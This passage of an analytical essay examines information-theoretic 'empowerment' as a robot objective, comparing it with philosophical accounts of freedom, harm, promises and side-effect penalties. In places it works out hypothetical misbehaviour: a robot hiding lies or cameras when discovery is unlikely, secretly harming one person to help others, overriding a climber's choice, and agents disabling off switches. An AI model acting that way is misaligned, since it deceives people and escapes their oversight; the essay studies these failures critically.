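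The correction works for the meal, which is over by the end of the evening, but not for the couple who want a child. They give up options for decades, and they do not do it for a short-term pleasure or, in the case of most parents, to gain more options later.

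## Whether having more options is a moral good

A defender of empowerment can accept that the couple do nothing wrong by having a child. Options might be one good among several, and parents give some of them up for the sake of a family. This defence works only if having more options is good for a person, other things being equal, and if empowerment counts options in a way that matches how good they are. Economists and political philosophers have argued about both claims for decades, mostly outside robotics.

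### Why empowerment ranks by size

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome. Anyone who knows what a person did then also knows what the person will perceive, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(S′). As Salge, Glackin and Polani show, H(S′) is greatest when every reachable reading is equally likely, which gives

E = log₂ N

where N is the number of outcomes the person can reach and tell apart. An equal spread is always possible. In the proof in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), one picks a single sequence of actions for each outcome and then chooses among those sequences with equal probability.

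The logarithm rises whenever N does, so in a world without chance, a robot that maximises human empowerment ranks option sets by size alone.

Economists know this ranking as the cardinality rule. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to accept it:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom.
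- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof starts from the no-choice axiom, by which {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Independence lets us add c to both, so {a, c} and {b, c} also rank equally. Two pairs with nothing in common, such as {a, c} and {b, d}, rank equally too, because {b, c} shares an option with each and so ranks equally with both. The same reasoning applies to triples and larger sets, so all sets of the same size rank equally. By monotonicity, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}, and since all triples rank equally and all pairs rank equally, every triple ranks above every pair. Repeating this step shows that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

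In a world without chance, empowerment satisfies all three axioms. Anyone who thinks it ranks two option sets wrongly as a measure of freedom must therefore reject at least one of the axioms.

The theorem determines only the order, however, and gives no reason to use a logarithm. Suppose a robot can give somebody four possible outcomes for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of giving them one or 16. A robot that averaged the logarithm would be indifferent, since both choices are worth 2 bits on average. A robot that averaged the number of outcomes would take the gamble, since 8.5 is more than 4, and the axioms don't determine which robot is right.

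### Dreadful options and similar options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that three dreadful options do not seem to give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones, although they do under the cardinality rule. A patient choosing among three agonising treatments has the same empowerment, 1.58 bits, as one choosing among three painless treatments, provided all the treatments leave the patient equally able to act afterwards. Sen also rejected the no-choice axiom. He thought freedom includes being able to live as one wishes, so somebody whose only option is the one they want is freer than somebody whose only option is one they hate.

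*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the objection with two menus, one containing only a good apple and the other only a rotten one. It also describes a way to avoid the objection, associated with the economist Robert Sugden, which is to count only options that somebody could reasonably prefer. A person might reasonably prefer an apple to an orange or the reverse, but nobody would reasonably prefer the rotten apple to the good one. Adding a rotten apple to a menu with a good one therefore adds no freedom, which contradicts strict monotonicity. In the version that Ferreira and colleagues tested, a good apple alone also ranks above a rotten apple alone, so the no-choice axiom fails too.

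Another objection is that the axioms ignore how similar the options are. A choice between a red car and a blue car seems smaller than one between a red car and a train. But the no-choice axiom makes a blue car alone equal to a train alone, and independence keeps the sets equal when a red car is added to each. Pattanaik and Xu recognised this problem themselves. People who think the choice with the train is larger usually reject independence. One alternative, in *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993), is to compare the range that the options span, so that a new option counts for more if it extends the range.

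Ferreira and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge such cases. They asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the insurance plans of two fictional men who needed a minor operation. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, with ratings for staff and comfort. For each pair of plans, participants said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan, all things considered. The table gives five of the 15 comparisons, with percentages for the first plan, the second plan and "the same".

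| First plan | Second plan | More freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| one good hospital | one mediocre hospital | 42 / 3 / 55 | 87 / 3 / 11 |
| two hospitals | the same two and a similar one | 6 / 73 / 21 | 8 / 52 / 40 |
| two hospitals | the same two and a dissimilar one | 7 / 75 / 18 | 10 / 60 / 31 |
| two hospitals | the same two and a very bad one | 15 / 55 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 48 |
| three poorer hospitals | one much better hospital | 69 / 24 / 8 | 16 / 73 / 12 |

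In the first row, a slim majority agreed with the no-choice axiom and a large minority agreed with Sen. Similarity between the options hardly mattered. However, two hospitals with nearly the same ratings are still different places, and perhaps differ more than two cars of different colours do as ways to travel.

The bigger contrast is between the last two columns, where 68 per cent of participants followed a rule based mainly on size when judging freedom, but only 16 per cent did when judging which plan was better. Most people apparently accept the cardinality rule as a measure of how free somebody is, but not of how well off that person is. A robot that maximises empowerment uses a measure of freedom as if it were a measure of welfare.

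The survey also offers some support for empowerment. In 48 per cent of the cases where participants thought one plan offered more freedom but no better hospital, they still preferred it. Some participants also faced cases where they thought the plan with more freedom had a worse best hospital, and a third of them preferred that plan at least once. Many people therefore seem to value freedom of choice for its own sake. However, the participants were judging small menus on behalf of strangers, and even a majority can be wrong about what is good.

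### Which differences the robot counts

Salge and Polani have an answer to the case of the cars, because empowerment counts only outcomes that the modelled sensors can tell apart. If an engineer models a person as perceiving the means of transport but not its colour, the two cars count as one outcome and offer 0 bits, while a car and a train offer 1 bit. If the modelled person confuses the two colours 10 per cent of the time, the two cars offer 0.53 bits, as the faulty buttons did. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out a related effect in one method for speeding up the calculation, where a little noise favours sequences of actions whose results lie further apart.

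"Similar" then means "hard to tell apart", which is often the wrong kind of similarity. Two unlabelled bottles, one of medicine and one of poison, look the same until somebody drinks from them. If the effects come after the horizon, the robot counts the bottles as one outcome. But if the modelled person can see the difference between two shades of grey paint, the robot counts them as two outcomes, even if nobody cares about the difference.

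Salge and Polani write that choosing a robot's sensors in effect determines which distinctions are relevant. For a robot with many sensors, they suggest selecting the ones associated with "capabilities worth preserving". Deciding what is worth preserving is a value judgement. The original appeal of empowerment was that it didn't depend on what actions and states mean, but choosing sensors makes it partly depend on that again.

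The engineer cannot reduce the problem to a question of fact by modelling human senses as they are, because human senses register too much. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Since each sequence of actions leaves a different record, the agent has the same empowerment everywhere. They call a version of this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the all-powerful, all-knowing gods who had to act through humans of limited power for anything interesting to happen.

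A prisoner in a single cell can feel the difference between standing still and pushing against each of the four walls. If the model includes those sensations, the prisoner has five distinguishable outcomes and 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as a person on an open floor. The prisoner scored 0 in the earlier example only because the model included nothing but position. An engineer who wants the robot to take imprisonment into account therefore has to leave these sensations out of the model, even though the prisoner really has them.

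*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how a robot can go badly wrong if it counts every visible difference. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can make the goals reachable, or it can block them and activate a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals. With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, so there are only 13, or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore chooses the board and blocks the goals.

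Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of events, while the original definition counts only end states. The board also scores higher on that definition, because three steps can leave the switches in 64 different arrangements (6 bits), while the goals offer five end states (2.32 bits).

An engineer could make the robot ignore the switches by leaving them out of the model of what the person perceives. But the engineer would do this because none of the person's goals involves the switches. If the person were a musician and the switches were the keys of a small synthesiser, the engineer would want to keep them in the model.

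Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to goals through "goal revelation", the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person was trying to do. They prove that it cannot exceed empowerment. Goal revelation is 0 with the board, because events go the same way whatever the person wants, and 2 bits when the four goals are reachable.

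Goal revelation isn't a good objective either. Suppose one drinks machine gives people the drink they want 90 per cent of the time, and another, with its two buttons swapped, gives them the wrong drink 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both give nothing. Both have a goal revelation of 0.9 bits, since an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal equally well from either machine.

The board is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The situation with the most empowerment was also the one with the most goal revelation 57.8 per cent of the time. So even when every outcome is a possible goal, the situation that gives people the most influence is often not the one that best serves their goals.

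Choosing sensors therefore involves a limited value judgement. An engineer has to decide which kinds of difference matter to people in general, such as where they are, whom they can talk to and whether they can eat. The robot still doesn't need to know what a particular person wants. But empowerment can no longer be called universal, because two engineers with different ideas about what matters will build robots that protect different things.

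The choice of sensors also doesn't answer Sen's objection, because it only determines whether two outcomes count as different and cannot make one count as better. Even if the model of the patient includes pain, three treatments that hurt in different ways still count as three options.

### What options might be good for

David Kreps, an economist, gave one of the clearest reasons for wanting more options in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). People often choose a menu now and an item from it later, and they don't know what they will want by then. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown brings none either. Somebody whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes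 and valued a menu A at

V(A) = sum over possible tastes s of p(s) · (value under s of the best item in A)

Here p(s) can be read as the probability of having taste s. An option adds value only if it would be better than everything else on the menu under some possible taste. This answers both earlier objections. Nobody will ever want the rotten apple, so it adds nothing. Suppose somebody is equally likely to want a car, no matter the colour, or a train, and getting what they want is worth 1. Then a menu of a red car and a blue car is worth 1/2, while a menu of a car and a train is worth 1.

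The cardinality rule is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, the person will want exactly one of them, and each is equally likely. A set of three is then worth 3/10 and a set of four is worth 4/10. Ranking by size is therefore sensible for a robot that knows nothing about what people want. If the robot knows that people want kitchens more often than store rooms, the outcomes are no longer equally likely, so a set's size no longer determines its value.

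On Kreps's account, flexibility is useful only because it leads to better choices later. The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom also has value as such, independent of the value of the particular things one is free to do. Ferreira and colleagues find reasons for this view in the literature, including John Stuart Mill's view that choosing exercises judgement and self-control, and Robert Nozick's that freedom lets people lead autonomous and so meaningful lives. Carter measures freedom by how much action is open to a person, so he can say that three dreadful options may offer as much freedom as three excellent ones but lack another kind of value.

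Of these accounts, Carter's is closest in spirit to empowerment. On this account, Sen's case is a weaker objection to using empowerment as a measure of freedom, but an equally strong objection to making it a robot's only objective. If freedom is one good among several, a robot that maximises only freedom will sacrifice the others, and may leave the patient with four agonising treatments to choose from instead of three painless ones.

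Sen wanted to judge how well people's lives go by their capabilities, meaning the combinations of things they are able to do and be. He compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Empowerment also distinguishes the two, because it depends on what each person could do. It reflects differences between people's bodies too, which also concerned Sen. For example, a flight of stairs increases the outcomes a person can reach if they can climb it, but not if they use a wheelchair.

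The two approaches differ over which abilities count. Sen left the choice of important capabilities largely to public discussion. Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, play and affiliation with other people. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each, and that more of one cannot make up for falling below the minimum in another. A single total in bits allows such compensation, so a robot could cut off somebody's access to their friends and offset the loss by giving them access to more rooms.

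### Enough options, and too many

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. He used two imaginary people to show that merely having choices is not enough. One is a man trapped in a pit for life, with enough food, who can decide when to eat, whether to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The other is a woman on a small island, where a fierce animal constantly hunts her. Everything she does affects whether she survives, and she never has time to think about anything else. Raz considered neither of them autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only desperate ones.

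The man's empowerment depends on the model. If the model contains only his position, he has 0 bits, which seems about right. If it includes what he can feel, eating, sleeping, scratching his ear and lying still give him four outcomes, or 2 bits over one step, which is more than the 1.58 bits of somebody walking down a corridor.

The woman is a harder case because she can run. Suppose she could reach 61 cells in five steps, but the animal would catch her on the way to all except 12. Counting death as one more outcome, she has log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits of empowerment, more than the 3.46 bits of someone standing safely in the worst cell of Klyubin and colleagues' maze. A longer horizon may not help, since she can keep running to different places for as long as she survives. Wherever she goes, she has to do what keeps her alive, and the formula has no term for that constraint.

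Adequacy also differs from size in having a threshold. Someone who already has a good choice of careers, friends and pastimes may be no more autonomous with ten more careers on offer. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin accepted that people need some choices to direct their own lives, but denied that more are always better. Choosing takes time, effort and information. A new option can also change the ones a person already has. Once prenatal tests exist, for instance, going without one becomes a choice, and other people may hold parents responsible for having a child with a disability whether or not they take the tests.

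Extra options can also expose people to threats. A robber has little to gain by threatening a shop assistant who has no key to the safe. A robot that maximised the assistant's empowerment would get them a key, unless its forward model included robbers.

Psychologists have looked for a more direct harm, which they call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passing shoppers, compared with 40 per cent for the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

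Later studies did not consistently find the same effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 experimental conditions covering about 5,000 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but it varied a great deal, and larger assortments helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Alexander Chernev and colleagues tried to explain this variation in a meta-analysis of 99 observations (2015). They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or they wanted to choose with as little effort as possible. So more choice doesn't generally make people worse off, but it can under conditions that researchers can partly predict.

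People's attitudes to having more options may depend on who is choosing. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by two of them in which participants valued a menu less than the best item on it. They suggest that people choosing for themselves may fear making a mistake, whereas people in their survey were judging for others.

There is also evidence that having too little control harms people. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued that people suffer psychologically when their actions seem to make no difference or to have random results. They also cite experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people controlling a device associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

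The experiments on overload mostly presented people with a set of products and asked them to choose. A robot can give somebody an option without presenting it. If it clears a blocked corridor, they don't have to stop and compare routes. Choice overload is therefore a better argument against an assistant that keeps offering people options than against one that quietly keeps options available. Dworkin's point about responsibility applies to both, because somebody who could have taken the other route may have to explain why they didn't.

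### Which accounts a robot could use

An engineer could build something from each of these accounts into an empowerment objective, but would have to supply different things.

| Account | What empowerment already provides | What the engineer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Carter | a quantity of freedom that ignores the quality of options | a way to measure how extensive each action is, and other goods to weigh against freedom |
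| Kreps | the right ranking when every outcome is equally likely to be the one wanted | the probabilities of different tastes, and how much each outcome is worth under them |
| Sen and Nussbaum | a measure of what people could do, given their bodies and surroundings | a list of important capabilities, a way to sense each, and a minimum for each |
| Raz | a low score for total confinement, if the model leaves out trivial differences | standards for variety and importance, and a test of whether survival dictates every choice |
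| Dworkin | nothing beyond the count | the costs of having an option, and a point at which to stop adding more |

Kreps's account would be the easiest to implement, because robots can estimate probabilities from how people generally behave. Heitzig and Potham's measure, which starts from a list of goals a person might have, already partly follows this approach. But a robot becomes less goal-agnostic as it learns more about people's tastes.

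To implement Nussbaum's account, an engineer could calculate empowerment separately for different sensors, as Salge and Polani do when they separate the person's perceptions from the robot's. One calculation might cover where people can go and another whom they can reach. The robot would then have to keep each result above its minimum before raising any further. This would work for mobility and perhaps for communication, but it is much less clear what sensor would detect whether somebody can form a plan of life or receives respect from others. Raz's account is even harder to implement, because whether an option is trivial depends on its place in a person's life, which may not show in any one outcome.

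The case for having more options is strongest when people have very few, or when nobody knows what they will need. It gets weaker as people gain options, and none of the evidence suggests that they benefit from having as many as possible. Using a logarithm reflects this only partly, because each new outcome adds less value than the last but always adds some. A robot that kept people above a decent minimum of options, and did not try to add more, would be easier to defend than one that maximised them. If the couple would still have an adequate range of options after having a child, such a robot would have no reason to stop them.

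## Harm, promises and paternalism

A robot that kept people above a decent minimum of options would mostly have to avoid taking options away. That seems close to the medical rule "first, do no harm", though how close depends on how much of what people call harm is a loss of options.

### Harm as a loss of options

The gravest harms generally lower a person's empowerment. Death reduces it to zero permanently. If someone who could take five steps within the robot's horizon breaks a leg and can take only two, they can reach 13 cells instead of 61, so their empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to 3.70. Locking somebody up or stealing their tools usually lowers their empowerment too. For this reason, Salge and Polani matched human empowerment to Asimov's First Law.

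Raz gives this idea some philosophical support in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he held that depriving people of opportunities, or of the ability to use them, is a way of harming them. But he thought people need only an adequate range of options, so on his view taking away one of twenty similar options need not harm anybody, whereas the formula gives a lower value every time an option is removed.

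The most widely accepted account of harm is comparative. An action harms a person if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a measure. They compare the person's actual utility, U, with the utility the person would have had if the agent had taken some default action, and they count only the shortfalls:

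harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − actual U)

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. But half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, counting a death as 1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

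A robot that maximised the patient's expected empowerment would have no preference between the two treatments, since each gives an 80 per cent chance of being alive and able to act. Richens and colleagues prove that this happens when a robot maximises any expected score. The expected gain from an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. To make an agent prefer treatment 1, they multiply the harm by 1 + λ, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". They also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent.

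An engineer could replace utility with empowerment in this formula. The robot would then count harm as lost options and choose treatment 1. However, the original formula uses the patient's own preferences, which can cover anything the patient minds, including things that don't reduce the patient's options.

### Preserving options and adding to them

Salge and Polani write of "maximizing, or at least preserving" human empowerment, but they do not discuss the difference, which is roughly that between beneficence and non-interference. For a robot that maximises human empowerment, leaving a door shut is as bad as shutting it, whereas most people think shutting it is worse. Richens and colleagues discuss an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have liked them, but she has only failed to benefit him, not harmed him.

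A robot that preserves options needs a baseline, a situation with which to compare the one it brings about. Researchers have studied baselines most closely in work on side effects, the unwanted changes that a machine makes while carrying out its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on which states of the world the robot can still bring about:

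penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

Here s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the robot is already at x and usually shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there. If the number of steps is ignored and an action puts three of ten states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.3. The robot maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. With a suitable multiple, it will walk round a vase in its way. It will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to get it.

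Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, each of which can lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | Example of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was when the robot started | takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | the world as it would be if the robot had never acted | rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
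| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at its last step | spills coffee in a car freely, because on a winding road doing nothing would mean a crash |

A robot that protects the starting state treats a person eating lunch as damage, because eating is irreversible. The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so a vase that the robot saved counts as a deviation, and the robot keeps incurring a penalty until it breaks the vase. The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once and avoided both faults in the experiments. The researchers themselves raised the coffee case as an unsolved problem.

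Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compares abilities to achieve goals instead of reachable states. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The robot then pays for any change in its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing at that step:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

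Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. The vertical bars mean that the penalty is the same for gains as for losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its off switch when somebody is about to use it, because disabling the switch improves the robot's prospects for nearly every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and found that as few as five goals could be enough. The version that planned nine steps ahead passed every test. It did not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, undo its own rescue of a vase or stop a pallet on its way to a person. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and one that used the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet. *Calibrating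 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the method to other ways of scoring actions and added a penalty weight that adjusts automatically to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

Both penalties measure what the robot can do rather than what people can do. A robot that locks its owner in the cellar and keeps the key can still reach a state in which the owner is in the garden, so it incurs very little penalty. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes the similar criticism that a state can remain reachable even when the person's own actions no longer affect whether it comes about.

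The obvious remedy, penalising any fall in the person's empowerment below the baseline, misses cases where the robot replaces one option with another, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Suppose somebody can go to the kitchen, bathroom, bedroom or study, and the robot locks the kitchen and opens the cellar. The person still has four rooms and 2 bits, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability, calculated for the person instead of the robot, would give a penalty of 0.2, because the person has lost access to one of the five rooms. It is the better measure for a robot that is supposed to leave people's lives alone.

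Neither version determines what the baseline should be. Richens and colleagues argue that people choose it case by case. A passer-by who does not treat a sick stranger has not harmed them, but a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment has, because doctors are expected to treat their patients. Alice would have harmed Bob if she had been a shop assistant and he had already paid for the clubs. A robot whose baseline is always to do nothing would keep the clubs and leave a trapped bystander where he is.

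Sometimes choosing a default action isn't enough to decide whether someone was harmed, either. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him, which stops Eve from stealing both. Bob is better off than if Alice had done nothing, but she has still robbed him. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots him first so that he dies without pain. Many people would say that she has not harmed him. The two cases have the same causal structure, so Richens and colleagues conclude that one must also decide whether to count the effect of Alice's action on what Eve does. The same decision is needed when a robot locks a door a minute before the caretaker would have locked it, and the empowerment formula provides no way to make it.

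### Pain that leaves every option open

Suppose a patient in pain can still walk normally and reach 61 cells within the robot's horizon. A painkiller would slow them to four steps in the time they now take five, and they could then reach only 41 cells. Their empowerment would fall from 5.93 bits to 5.36, so a robot that maximised it would withhold the drug. A robot that only preserved their empowerment would have the same reason to do so.

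A longer horizon helps if the pain will eventually exhaust the patient or keep them in bed, but not if the pain lasts an hour and has no after-effects.

Giving the modelled person a sense of pain can make things worse, because pain that they can switch on and off increases the number of outcomes they can choose between. If they wore a button that gave them a harmless but painful electric shock, they could reach each cell with or without the shock. This would double the number of outcomes and add 1 bit to their empowerment, just as a button that played a tune would. Pain that stayed the same whatever they did would not change the number of outcomes.

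An engineer could copy the fix that Guckelsberger and colleagues used for wounds in their dungeon game, and assume that people in pain fail more often at whatever they try. The robot would then have a reason to relieve pain, but it would have just as much reason to give someone a stimulant that let them function while still in pain.

Some accounts of harm count pain directly. Richens and colleagues mention one by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as harms. Option counting captures disability and death well. Whether it captures disease or deformity depends on what they prevent the person from doing, and it often misses pain and discomfort altogether.

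*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival formal definition of harm. It comes from active inference, a theory on which living things act to make their perceptions fit their model of the world. That model includes how things ought to go from the creature's point of view. A person's well-being is the logarithm of the probability that their model gives to what they perceive, and harm is the negative of that. Unwanted pain would usually count as harm, because the person's model gives it a low probability. But the definition mixes what people want with what they expect, so it seems to imply that pain harms people less once they have learnt to expect it.

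### Lies and hidden cameras

Suppose a person can go to the kitchen, the study or the garden, and the robot falsely tells them that the garden door is locked. Their empowerment is still log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because the door would open if they tried it, and the formula uses the best possible mix of actions whether or not the person knows enough to choose it.

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so this lie can lower it. If the person used to choose equally among the three places and now chooses equally between two, it drops from 1.58 bits to 1. But it also rewards some lies. If somebody always went to the kitchen, the robot could raise their effective empowerment from zero to 1.58 bits by inventing stories that sent them to all three places equally often.

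Many lies don't change what people do. A robot might tell its owner that a dead sister had forgiven them. This lie takes away none of the owner's options and may comfort them. An objective based on well-being would also have trouble ruling out this lie. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent may still deceive people when that serves their well-being, and give white lies as an example.

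Secret surveillance is worse for the proposal, because transfer empowerment, the person's influence on what the robot perceives, rewards it. If the robot cannot see into the person's room, this influence may be zero. A hidden camera that shows which of five cells the person steps into raises the influence to 2.32 bits. The person loses nothing by this measure, and the robot can use the pictures to improve its predictions about them.

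With a longer horizon, the robot would also take into account what happens if it is caught. Someone who catches it lying may ignore its next warning, and someone who finds the camera may stop inviting friends home. The robot can avoid those losses by being honest or by making sure that nobody finds out, and it would hide the lie or the camera whenever doing so is useful and the risk of discovery is low enough. A richer model of what the person perceives would not solve this, because a camera they never notice would not appear in it. The objection remains that people have a claim not to be deceived or secretly watched, even if they never find out, and an engineer would have to add that as a separate rule.

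### Promises

Empowerment gives a robot a reason to be reliable, since its owner has less influence over a robot that sometimes breaks its promises. But as with the reversed buttons, a robot that always did the opposite of what it promised would score just as well as one that always kept its promises.

Promises matter most when breaking them looks attractive. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that the prospect of a slightly better result does not entitle a person to break a promise. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses actions only by their future consequences, so a promise it made yesterday affects its choice only through the consequences of keeping or breaking it.

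A longer horizon includes some of those consequences, since people stop relying on a robot that lets them down. But it makes no difference to a promise made to somebody who is dying. A dying owner might ask the robot to deliver a letter to an old friend, and the robot might agree. The owner will soon have 0 bits of empowerment whatever the robot does. The letter might give the friend more options, but the robot would have the same reason to deliver it if it had promised nothing.

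People also value their own promises because a promise takes an option away. Someone with four ways to spend an evening has 2 bits of empowerment. Once they have promised to have dinner with a friend, they have only one acceptable way to spend it. If the robot's model includes only what is physically possible, the promise makes no difference to the robot. If the model treats breaking the promise as impossible, the person's empowerment falls to 0 bits, and the robot would rate a "maybe" above the promise. Friendships often open up more options later, so a longer horizon can make the promise worthwhile, but only for the sake of those options.

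Some people bind themselves against their own later wishes. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An empowerment-maximising robot in the crew would untie him if it looked only one step ahead, but would leave him tied if it foresaw the shipwreck. It is harder for the robot to help somebody who asks it to keep their phone until they have finished a letter, because they are in no danger and giving the phone back as soon as they ask increases their options.

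A robot that preserves options relative to a baseline can handle promises better. Bob's payment for the golf clubs changed the default, so keeping them from him became a harm. An engineer could similarly let each promise reset the robot's baseline to the situation in which the robot keeps that promise, so that breaking it would count as taking something away. The robot would need a record of what it has promised and to whom, and a way to tell when a promise no longer binds.

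### Killing one person to save five

Judith Jarvis Thomson described a transplant surgeon in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Five of his patients will die without new organs, and he could save them by cutting up one healthy person. Most people think he must not do this.

Suppose a robot surgeon maximises the total empowerment of everyone affected, and each healthy person has 5.93 bits. If killing one person would save five others, it would remove 5.93 bits and preserve 29.65, so the robot would operate. Increasing the number of cells a person can reach from 58 to 61 adds 0.073 bits, so the robot would also kill one person to give 82 others three more cells each, even if this saved no lives.

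A robot surgeon that looks further ahead may decide not to operate, because people would avoid hospitals if they knew that robots did this. But as with the lies, that gives the robot a reason to operate in secret. Better sensors make no difference, since the robot already knows that the healthy person will die.

Harm aversion can stop the robot from killing one person to save five. If doing nothing is the default, each person's gain or loss is counted separately, and every life counts as 1, the robot kills only if 5 is greater than 1 + λ, so any λ above 4 prevents it. But at λ = 4.5 the robot would still kill one person to save six. An infinite λ would rule out killing however many lives it would save, but it would also rule out every medicine that carries the slightest risk of harm. A λ above 4 also stops the robot from diverting a runaway train from five people towards one, which many people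 consider permissible. To treat the two cases differently, the robot would need to distinguish between using a person as a means and harming them as a side effect, which it can't do by counting lost options because the number is the same in both cases.

### The climber and the cliff

Suppose a climber can reach 16 places in the next period, one of which is the top of a dangerous cliff, so she has 4 bits of empowerment. If the robot bars the cliff, she has 15 places, or 3.907 bits. If it leaves her free, she has a 10 per cent chance of dying before the following period. The robot adds up her expected empowerment over the periods it considers.

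| Periods considered | Leave her free | Bar the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 bits | 3.91 bits |
| Two | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 bits | 2 × 3.907 = 7.81 bits |

A robot that looks one period ahead leaves her free, but one that looks two periods ahead blocks her way to the cliff, as it does whenever her risk of dying is above 4.7 per cent. The further ahead the robot looks, the less risk it allows. If she would face the same risk in every period, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent over ten periods and 0.05 per cent over a hundred.

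The calculation does not include her wish to climb. The cliff counts as one place in 16, whether she has trained all her life to climb it or will only pass by.

Salge presented empowerment as a protection against this kind of treatment. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), an article from the journal's publisher, he said that people do not want to be "oppressively protected by robots to minimize any chance of harm" and would rather have robots maintain their empowerment. The two aims do differ. A robot that minimised any chance of harm would keep the climber off the cliff at the slightest risk, and might not let her leave her house. The empowerment robot would let her out. If staying at home left her only five places, she would have 2 × 2.32 = 4.64 bits over two periods, far fewer than the 7.6 she has when free. At the cliff, though, a modest risk of death outweighs the few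 bits she gives up by staying away.

Salge could reply that blocking her way is seldom the robot's best action. If the robot removed the danger by holding her rope, she would have 8 bits of empowerment over two periods, more than with any barrier. The objective therefore favours making dangerous activities safer over preventing them, which is an advantage over an objective that only avoids injury. But this helps only if the robot can bring the risk below the limit, which falls as the horizon gets longer.

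Part of the robot's caution comes from the logarithm, but dropping it would only delay the result. If the robot counted places instead of bits, it would leave her free over two periods, because 16 + 0.9 × 16 = 30.4 is more than 2 × 15 = 30. Over three periods it would bar her way, because 45 is more than 43.4.

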